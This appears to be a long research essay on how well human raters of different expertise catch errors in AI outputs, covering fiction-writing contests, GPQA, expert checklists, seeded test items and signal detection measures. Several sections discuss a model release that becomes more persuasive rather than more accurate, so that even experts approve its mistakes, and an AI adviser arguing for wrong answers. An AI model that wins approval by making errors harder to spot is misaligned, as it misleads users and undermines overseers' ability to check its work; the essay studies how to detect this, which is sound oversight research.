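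The models attempted the task in two ways. The first was *prompting*, in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received only the same instructions as the writers. Their developers have since replaced all three models. The second was *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts. The researchers bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into that author's prose, leaving out the passages used in the contest.

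Readers compared one human passage with one AI passage, without knowing who wrote either. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it. The trained readers were the 28 writers themselves, who never judged their own work. The 516 general readers were college-educated people from the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited online. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

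### Both groups came to prefer the AI

The researchers report odds ratios, the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A value above 1 means readers chose the AI passage more often. The table also shows how often readers chose the AI passage. For prompting, this rate is averaged over the three models.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
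| Prompting, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompting, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuning, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuning, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the readers' choices were because each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage. With only two options, these odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that trained readers chose the human passage about 2.7 times as often as the AI passage, not eight times.

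With prompting alone, general readers preferred the AI passages on quality but had no clear preference on style. Trained readers strongly preferred the human passages on both. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages on both, and the difference between the groups on quality fell from 30 points to 12.

The prompting results cover three models and 50 authors, but the fine-tuning results cover one model and 30 authors, so it is fairer to compare only the results for GPT-4o. Trained readers preferred its prompted passages for quality 19% of the time and its fine-tuned passages 58% of the time. For general readers, the figure rose from 62% to 70%. The gap between the two groups narrowed because the trained readers' figure rose about five times as much.

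### One experiment, counted in two ways

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report results from 28 trained readers and 131 general readers. They decided each pair by majority vote, with three trained readers or five general readers voting. These are the shares of pairs in which the majority thought the human passage was better written:

| | Trained readers | General readers | Difference (points) |
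| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 |

Trained readers moved 44.9 points towards the AI, and general readers moved 12.9. On style, the difference between the groups went from 19.3 points to −1.1.

This does not independently confirm the first study. Both papers describe 28 writers who also served as judges, the same 50 authors, and the same numbers of prompted and fine-tuned pairs (150 and 90). They also give the same ethics approval number and matching levels of agreement among the trained readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe the other paper as an analysis of a larger dataset. Both papers almost certainly use the same judgements from trained readers. The 131 general readers are probably among the 516, although the researchers don't confirm this.

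The percentages differ partly because majority voting exaggerates a preference. In the prompting condition, trained readers chose the human passage for quality in 73% of individual judgements, but the majority favoured it in 82.7% of pairs.

The remaining 6.7-point difference was not statistically significant, so the groups seemed to have converged, but 90 pairs are too few to show that a difference has disappeared. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about −7 to 21 points, which includes the 12 points found in the larger sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their earlier analysis, with fewer general readers, had also suggested convergence. With 516 general readers, the remaining difference was clear for quality (p < 0.0001) and less certain for style (p = 0.021). The difference therefore became much smaller but probably did not close.

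### Taste and checking ability

A novice who accepts that an insulin brand is a painkiller lacks a fact, and would presumably change the verdict after learning it. A reader who prefers short, clear sentences may understand exactly why a writer used a long one and still dislike it. The novice's mistake comes from weak *checking ability*, and the reader's preference comes from *taste*, meaning what a person values in writing. Both can make a group's approval differ from experts' approval, but only weak checking ability means the group is missing errors.

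Whether researchers measure approval or correctness depends partly on the question they ask. One general reader, judging an imitation of the novelist David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were unbearably long. As a judgment of quality, the complaint expresses a common taste, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason for thinking the passage unlike Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. The question about style comes closer to having a right answer because readers had the original in front of them, though they could still reasonably disagree about which features matter most.

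Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked all their readers to explain their choices. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and how these served the theme. They also pointed to particular lines more often.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found a similar division statistically in *The Reader is the Metric*. They combined five collections of stories and film synopses, 1,471 texts in all, with ratings from 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, readability and changes in emotional tone. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would rate higher, then grouped the readers by the features that contributed most to the predictions.

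The readers formed two groups that largely matched their expertise, although the models had no information about their expertise. The most useful features for the group of mostly lay readers included sentence length, grammatical complexity, range of vocabulary and readability. Those for the group of mostly critics and professional writers included variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Literature students were split between the two groups, as might be expected of intermediate readers.

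This supports the idea that trained and lay readers want different things from fiction, but the two groups mostly came from different collections and so judged different texts. Business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while one set of experts compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. If sentence length hardly varies within a collection, it can't predict readers' preferences there, even if they care about it. Some of the apparent difference in taste could therefore come from the texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by showing both groups the same pairs, and the reasons their readers gave suggest a similar division.

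The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for trained readers and from 0.08 to 0.26 for general readers. This agreement could equally come from a shared education, whereas in medicine agreement among experts might be a sign of knowledge. The trained readers were judging passages by people from the same kind of programme, and some said in interviews that MFA programmes push students towards a similar style. Their early preference for the human passages may have been partly a preference for that style.

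### Better writing or missing cues

The trained readers may have come to favour the AI writing because fine-tuning made it better. Fine-tuning may also have removed the features by which they recognised AI prose and marked it down. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that clichés, awkward phrasing and overly ornamental language were such features, and that their removal could explain why the trained readers' judgments changed so much.

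Results from the AI detector Pangram give this some support. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Under prompting, trained readers were less likely to choose passages with high detector scores, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that relationship. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for a statistically insignificant 1.3%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The detector separated prompted AI text from human text almost perfectly, so disliking high-scoring passages is nearly the same as preferring human ones. After fine-tuning, hardly any passages had high scores, which left little variation to study. Clichés explained only about a sixth of the original relationship, and they are also faults in their own right, so deleting "my heart raced" from a story makes it better as well as less typical of AI.

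The trained readers' agreement on quality suggests that they weren't just guessing without the cues. Guessing should have lowered their agreement after fine-tuning, but their kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.67. They still had shared reasons for choosing one passage over another, and they chose the human one 42% of the time. This is consistent with a real improvement in the writing, although the fine-tuned pairs contained only 30 different AI passages.

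Their shared reasons may also have had more to do with polish than literary merit. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages, but describe no similar correction of the human-written passages. One writer said afterwards that they had looked mainly for readability and might have picked the easier passage over the more original one.

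Researchers could test the explanations by changing only the cues. Marco and colleagues recommend experiments of this general kind, which vary one feature at a time. An editor could remove clichés and other signs of AI from GPT-4o's prompted passages without changing the scene, point of view or structure, and add the same signs to its fine-tuned passages. If the cues were the whole explanation, trained readers should choose the edited prompted passages about 58% of the time instead of 19%, and the edited fine-tuned passages about 19% instead of 58%. Smaller changes would suggest that fine-tuning had also improved something else.

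Readers may mark down a cliché because it is bad writing or because they take it as a sign of AI authorship, so the experiment would also need to vary who they think wrote the passage. Researchers could randomly label each passage as written by a person or an AI, and explain the deception afterwards. Readers who object to clichés as bad writing should mark them down under either label, while those who treat them as evidence of AI should mind them less when they think a person wrote the passage.

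These tests would show what trained readers respond to, but not how well they spot errors. Measuring that requires faults everyone can agree on, such as a character who leaves the room and then speaks in it. Researchers could plant the same faults in prompted, fine-tuned and human passages, ask each group to find them, and calculate a false approval rate for each rater level. If trained readers missed more of the faults in fine-tuned prose than in prompted prose, the style would be making errors harder for them to notice. Readers could also check each passage against the summaries in the original contest to see whether it includes the events it was supposed to include.

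### When approval is the only measurement

The same difficulty arises with questions that have right answers if nobody checks the answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and experts and novices both approve 90% of its correct answers. Both groups then approve more of a new release's answers. The table gives two possible explanations, calculated from the approval identity.

| | Answers correct | False approval rate, experts | False approval rate, novices | Approval, experts | Approval, novices |
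| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old release | 40% | 10% | 50% | 42% | 66% |
| New release, more accurate | 60% | 10% | 50% | 58% | 74% |
| New release, more persuasive | 40% | 37% | 63% | 58% | 74% |

Approval is identical in the last two rows, and in both the gap between experts and novices narrows from 24 points to 16. In one, the model makes fewer mistakes for the groups to disagree about. In the other, it makes as many mistakes as before, but experts now approve more than a third of them. A developer who recorded only approval could not tell which had happened, and might take the growing agreement as progress when experts had started to miss errors too.

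## How far experts can serve as the check

A verified record of correct answers would have distinguished the more accurate release from the more persuasive one. In many fields the only such record is expert judgement, and sandwiching also relies on experts for the final verdict. But experts in recent studies have got questions in their own subjects wrong, overlooked invented references and disagreed about what makes a response good. Their verdicts can still show that one group misses more errors than another, but not how many errors either group misses.

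### Questions that experts can answer and others can't

Some of the clearest evidence that expertise matters comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. Other specialists in the same field and skilled people from outside it then tried to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes identified in retrospect. The outsiders got 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could search the whole web.

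Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, these scores mean that the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. Expertise made a large difference, but the specialists still didn't know the answers to nearly half the questions. They may be better at checking answers than at finding them.

Researchers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both experts who tried it were right and most of the non-experts were wrong. This rule makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also builds a difference between experts and non-experts into the set. Anyone using Diamond to compare rater levels would need new raters, because the original raters' answers determined which questions were included.

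The answer key still isn't perfect. Experts rechecked the Diamond questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) and marked seven (3.5%) as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. *VeRA* (2026) reports an average of 79% for 16 models from 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview highest at 86.7%. A model with that top score is marked wrong on about 26 questions, and as many as seven of those could be due to errors in the answer key.

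Such faults are hard to find without experts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 Diamond questions, where stronger models tended to agree on a plausible answer that the key marks wrong. Either the key is mistaken or the models share a misconception. The auditors counted the key as correct, because people outside the field can't reliably judge these questions.

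A model that outscores its checkers creates a further problem. Suppose a model answers 87% of a set of four-option questions correctly, an expert working alone answers 65% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will choose different answers on about 42% of the questions. On those, the model will be right 73% of the time, the expert will be right 20% of the time, and both will be wrong 7% of the time. An expert who rejected every answer that differed from their own would mostly be rejecting correct ones. Reading the model's reasoning could help the expert recognize a correct answer, but it could also persuade them to accept a wrong one.

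### What experts check and what they overlook

Someone who knows a subject well may still not look for errors in the right place. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience questioned an AI system about their own papers. Each wrote 12 questions and talked through the system's answers, first freely and then with a checklist of common errors.

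Without the checklist, all ten experts found places where the system had misunderstood their papers, and eight found wrong details in answers that were broadly right. One noticed that the system said a diffractive optic works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, when it works by diffraction. But only one of the ten set out to check the full citations. Others came across false ones by chance, such as an expert who saw a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight experts found invented citation details by the paper's tally, although its text names only five.

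Anyone with a library catalogue and enough time can check a reference, so a novice with the checklist might have done better on citations than most of these experts did without it. An expert's false approval rate therefore depends on instructions as well as knowledge, and a fair comparison of rater levels has to give everyone the same instructions.

The experts always used the checklist second, so they may have found some of the extra errors simply by reading the answers again. They also found its 34 questions tiring. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small and fairly old model, and current systems may invent fewer citations.

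### Disagreements of principle

Experts can also read a response carefully, miss nothing and still reach opposite verdicts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. After 90 minutes of training, each rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD.

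Ratings were least reliable for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response sets out the limits of an AI. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. The most lenient gave 170 responses a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

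The two psychiatrists disagree about what a chatbot should have to tell its users. This is a *disagreement of principle*, and an answer key can't settle it. They could agree about exactly what a response says, including whether it contains a reminder, and still give it a 2 and a 4. Pointing out a missed detail can correct an error, but it wouldn't resolve this disagreement or a difference of taste in fiction.

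Researchers could test why raters disagree by letting them exchange reasons and rate again. If the ratings converge, someone had probably missed something, and if they stay apart, the raters probably hold different standards. Jafari and colleagues are wary of long discussions because raters may converge just to fit in with the group. They interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings instead, but the psychiatrists may have been rationalising their earlier choices. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. The paper also describes its harm scale in two opposite ways, so it is unclear whether the strict psychiatrist saw the most harm or the least.

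Disagreements over principle can't always be clearly separated from errors. Whether a reminder leads people to seek help or drives them away is a factual question, and good evidence on it might reduce the psychiatrists' disagreement. That evidence would take months or years to collect, and a rater looking at one response doesn't have it.

A novice who liked most of the responses would seem reasonable compared with the lenient psychiatrist and far too uncritical compared with the strict one. Averaging the psychiatrists' ratings would produce a standard that none of them holds. It would be better to ask whether the response says it comes from an AI, because that question has a correct answer.

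### Research papers and proofs

Research is harder to judge because often nobody knows the answer in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

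Kirgis and colleagues wanted better-informed judges for AI research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

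One of the agents' papers was about the personas that language models adopt, and its reviewer found the choice of experiments bizarre. The other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agent tried a few signals, found that none worked well and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap", and a careful reader from another field could have seen why. But the complaint that the paper's main contribution repeated earlier work depended on knowing that work.

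The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the tiny sample and the lack of an objective answer. Several findings still support the rejections. AI reviewing tools flagged many of the same faults, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings.

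However, reviewers who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The study includes no good paper that the reviewers could have wrongly rejected, so it can't measure their true approval rate. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviews, and it also applies to the human ones. Adding an unlabelled paper on the same question by another group of researchers would have helped.

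A mathematical proof is either valid or not, so experts should eventually agree about it, but their first impressions can be wrong. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge in which AI systems attempted ten research problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February. The Sociable quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "based on feedback from experts" at least six were believed correct, including the one for problem 2. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five as likely to be correct. The company had concluded from the organisers' commentary and further analysis that its proof for problem 2 was wrong.

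This is a weaker case than a journal accepting a false proof, because OpenAI didn't name the experts or publish what they said about problem 2. But it wasn't the only proof that seemed credible at first. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several such submissions almost as soon as they could read them.

For the next round, the organisers recruited 30 specialist referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees judged each of 39 solutions without knowing which of four AI systems had produced it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor repairs. Even with specialist referees, some solutions were so close to the borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain, according to Scientific American.

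The referees often found that the AI solutions worked through routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest ones superficially. Some solutions cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A student who could follow only the routine steps would find almost nothing wrong, and might approve a proof that a specialist would reject.

### Credentials and measured ability

The experts in these studies qualified through their degrees, jobs or publications. A degree shows that someone once learned a subject. Someone with long experience may have worked in a different part of the subject or received little feedback on their mistakes. At Hannover, the doctor with one year of experience reported more errors in the chatbot's answers than the doctor with four years.

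Researchers can measure checking ability directly by hiding *seeded items*, outputs whose correctness they already know, among the ones they want judged. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with PhD-level specialists who checked claims in AI-written research reports. Every specialist had published peer-reviewed research in the field, proposed the questions for the reports and picked the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were seeded, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing these hidden tests. They were confident in their verdicts but judged only 60.8% of the seeded claims correctly.

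That figure is hard to interpret because 120 of the 143 seeded claims contained planted errors, so a person who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists got 87 right. If a verdict counted as right when it correctly judged whether a claim was supported, they must have approved between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, a false approval rate of 28% to 47%, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they recognised. Reporting the true and false approval rates separately would have removed this uncertainty.

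Seeded items would also let researchers sort raters into levels by measured checking ability, h − f, instead of by credentials. This takes a fair number of items, because small tests are imprecise. If a rater approves 30% of errors in the long run, a test with 20 seeded errors estimates that rate to within about 20 points either way, and a test with 80 errors to within about 10. The later comparison between levels needs fresh items, because some raters will have reached the top level by luck and will do worse next time.

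Planted errors may not resemble a model's ordinary mistakes. For *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions to the Diamond questions, and experts revised them where they could to make the errors more likely to fool a non-expert. Those items would probably exaggerate the difference between rater levels. A model's own answers to questions with a reliable answer key are a safer source of test items.

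Huang and colleagues also found that the specialists did much better when they reviewed an AI system's verdicts and evidence. These are the results of the first such review:

| Before the review | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist and AI both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist and AI both wrong | 16 | 0 |

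The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4%, compared with 72.7% for the AI alone. After two more reviews with stronger systems, their accuracy reached 90.9%. Some of this gain may have come from seeing the same claims again. The specialists corrected none of the mistakes they shared with the AI (last row), which is the most important result for building a reference. If the AI is closely related to the model under study, the remaining mistakes may be ones that model tends to make.

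### Comparing rater levels when the experts err

Suppose experts supply the reference, and a share q of the answers they mark wrong are actually right. If the other raters' verdicts are unrelated to the experts' mistakes, a group's measured false approval rate will be

(1 − q)f + qh

With q = 0.2 and h = 0.9, a true novice rate of 50% is measured as 58%, and a true intermediate rate of 30% as 42%. Both measured rates are too high, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 16, but novices still approve more wrong answers than intermediates do. As at Hannover, the experts' own rate can't be measured against this reference.

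Experts and other raters often make related mistakes, since a wrong answer that an expert approves will usually get a novice's approval too. When experts approve a wrong answer, it is counted as correct, so no other rater is marked wrong for approving it. If intermediates trained with the experts and miss more of the same errors than novices do, the intermediates will look more accurate than they are.

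The same problem can hide a change between releases. In this example, two releases each give 100 wrong answers, the experts recognise every correct answer, and any wrong answer that fools them fools everyone:

| | Earlier release | Later release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers that fool the experts | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong answers the experts catch | 90 | 70 |
| Novices' actual false approval rate | 50% | 60% |
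| Novices' measured rate | 40/90 = 44% | 30/70 = 43% |
| Intermediates' actual false approval rate | 30% | 45% |
| Intermediates' measured rate | 20/90 = 22% | 15/70 = 21% |

Novices correctly appear to be the weaker checkers in both releases. The later release's wrong answers are much more convincing to every group, and experts miss three times as many as in the earlier release, but the measured rates barely change.

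To detect the change, experts would have to judge the new release's answers to questions whose answer key doesn't depend on the experts' own judgment. Their false approval rate would then rise from 10% to 30%. Reusing the same planted errors with each release wouldn't reveal the change, because the new model's own mistakes, not the planted ones, have become more convincing.

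## What else could produce a gap among non-experts

A reliable answer key can show that novices approve more wrong answers from a new release than from the old one, but not why. A gap can appear even when a model has never learned to persuade anyone, as it did with Microsoft's translation system. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, raters may trust AI more than they used to, novices and experts may want different things, or the model's writing may have improved for harmless reasons.

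### Separating trust from discrimination

A rater who starts approving more wrong answers may have become more willing to approve everything, or less able to tell wrong answers from right ones. *Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures these two changes separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people catch inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

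The theory assumes that every answer gives the rater some impression of correctness. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the rater approves any answer whose impression passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and incorrect answers, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, k, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means that the rater tends to approve. Both follow from the true approval rate h and the false approval rate f:

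d′ = z(h) − z(f)

k = −½ [ z(h) + z(f) ]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Novices who approve 90% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones have a sensitivity of 1.28 and a criterion of −0.64. The table shows two ways their false approval rate could rise to 64%.

| | h | f | h − f | d′ | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
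| Earlier release | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Later release, raters more trusting | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 1.28 | −1.00 |
| Later release, raters discriminate less well | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.92 | −0.82 |

The measure h − f falls both when raters become more trusting and when wrong answers make a stronger impression on them. Only d′ distinguishes the two cases, because it stays the same when raters become more trusting but can still tell right from wrong as well as before. The criterion moves in both cases because it is measured from the midpoint between the average impressions made by right and wrong answers, and that midpoint shifts when wrong answers make a stronger impression. A more lenient criterion alone therefore does not show that raters have become more trusting.

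The two explanations predict approval rates for correct answers that differ by only five percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 430 judgements of correct answers for each release, even if every judgement were independent. A study that showed raters only wrong answers could not distinguish between the explanations.

In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, approval of wrong answers rose sharply, while approval of right answers fell with one reward model and rose only slightly with the other. Raters mainly got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Greater trust in AI can't explain this, because the raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

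In the two experiments on medical advice, Shekar and colleagues' participants had a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a criterion of about −1.4, while Denecke and Gabarron's had a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a criterion close to zero. The first group was therefore worse at telling the answers apart and far more inclined to approve.

These formulas assume that impressions of correct and incorrect answers vary equally. If they don't, a shift in the threshold alone can change the calculated sensitivity. Asking raters how confident they are, as Wen and colleagues did, gives several thresholds instead of one, which lets researchers test the assumption. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of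 answers. An expert who approves none of 20 wrong answers then has a false approval rate of 0.5/21, or about 2%.

### Errors that are harder to spot

A loss of sensitivity still doesn't prove persuasion, because the remaining errors may be subtler, as in the translation example. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how much the type of error matters. They showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

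Participants reported an error in 69% of the contradictory chains of reasoning and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. If not reporting an error counts as approval, sensitivity was about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for missing steps.

Suppose a model's flawed answers contain equal numbers of contradictions, inventions and omissions. At the approval rates Park and colleagues found, people would approve 42% of these answers. If the next release removed every contradiction and invention but kept the omissions, people would approve 61% of the remaining flawed answers. This is plausible because omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning Park and colleagues collected from six models. However, some participants may have noticed a missing step and thought it too obvious to need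 stating.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing errors of the same type, or by using only questions on which both releases give the same wrong answer. They can also have an editor shorten each wrong answer to its bare claim, such as "tazobactam is a sedative", and ask new raters to judge the claim alone. If novices accept more of the later release's claims than the earlier release's, the errors themselves have become harder to spot. If they accept more only when they see the full answers, the presentation is the cause. This second method works poorly for omissions, such as a missing warning, because there is no claim to restate.

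### Greater trust in AI

People might approve more wrong answers because they have learned to trust AI from years of useful answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how trust develops over a short series of conversations. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, an AI adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group.

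When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

This gives little support to the idea that trust grows with use, at least over five conversations. People who ask a chatbot about a rash or a contract rarely find out soon whether it was right, so their trust may stay high regardless of the model's accuracy. Trust could still grow over months as a product's reputation improves, but an experiment this short can't show that.

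People don't always lean towards accepting AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made decisions such as diagnosing skin cancer or spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, the person switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. Most of the AIs gave a label or a probability without arguing for it. The people had also already committed to an answer, unlike a rater who has none in mind.

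Berger and colleagues also grouped people by how well they did the tasks on their own, and found no systematic difference in sensitivity or criterion between high and low performers. Skill at a task may therefore be a poor guide to how well someone judges advice that contradicts them. High performers still had an advantage because they were right more often to begin with.

Changing a product's design can also move the threshold. When the model tested in *Is That Clear?* (2026) asked clarifying questions before answering, agreement with incorrect responses rose from 39% to 52%. Average confidence in using a response unchanged rose by about 8 points for correct responses and 6 for flawed ones, which looks more like a greater willingness to accept responses in general than to accept flawed ones in particular. A developer might add such questions for good reasons and still see novices approve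 more mistakes.

More acceptance can improve decisions when the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays of the AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9% because people followed the advice more often, not because they got better at distinguishing good advice from bad. Across the experiment, people rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

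The best way to test for growing trust is to have today's raters judge the old release's answers again, without telling them which release produced the answers. If approval of the same answers has risen, the raters have changed. Researchers could also randomly label the same answers as written by a human or an AI. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), but the AI and human advisers also argued differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust in the source.

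### Different standards

Novices may also approve an answer that experts reject because the two groups want different things from it. General readers, for example, preferred fiction that was easy to follow. If novices' preferences stay the same, they can't by themselves produce a change between releases, but a new release may come closer to what novices like.

As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, raters who understand "helpful" differently can each give consistent ratings, so repeating the questions won't reveal the difference. They recommend *differential item functioning* analysis, in which researchers match novices and experts who give similar ratings overall, then look for questions the two groups still answer differently. If the matched groups disagree mainly about whether an answer needs a safety warning, they probably have different ideas of what makes an answer good.

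Asking raters for one overall score makes the problem worse. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers score model outputs for quality and another group report specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less, perhaps because raters cared less about them or didn't bother to check.

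Asking only whether the answer is correct reduces the influence of other qualities but doesn't eliminate it. Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that belonged to a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though an off-topic statement can be true. Raters seem to form a general impression and let it affect their answers to narrower questions. A follow-up question can partly address this. After the rater gives a verdict, the researcher points out the error and asks whether the answer is still acceptable. A rater who changes the verdict had probably missed the error, while one who keeps it may not consider the error important.

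### Writing that improved for harmless reasons

Developers can improve a model's writing without rewarding it for pleasing anyone, for example by training it on better-written text. Novices who can't check a fact may take good writing as a sign of competence. That is reasonable if clear writers usually know their subject, but it stops working once a model writes its correct and incorrect answers equally well. Novices would then approve incorrect answers more often, even though training never favoured convincing mistakes.

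Hosking and colleagues ran an early test of how style affects error reports. They instructed language models to answer in either an authoritative or a cautious tone, and online workers marked the errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Workers reported too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

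Assertiveness and overall quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68). Llama 2, an RLHF-trained model, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues called this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The comparison is weak because the models differed in many other ways, and Cohere had trained one of the others on human preference scores. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, and the models refused to answer far more often.

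Park and colleagues separated style from content more carefully by changing only words that express certainty, such as "might" or "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The wording hardly changed their agreement with the AI or their trust in it. The effect on reported errors is clearer than the effect Denecke and Gabarron found for medical advice, where tentative wording barely affected how confident the chatbot seemed.

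But these averages appear to include the sound explanations, since the average for the flawed ones alone would be about 58%, higher than the figure for any tone. A confident tone may therefore have changed people's criterion, making them less likely to report an error whether or not there was one. It may also have reduced their sensitivity, since Park and colleagues found the largest effect for omissions.

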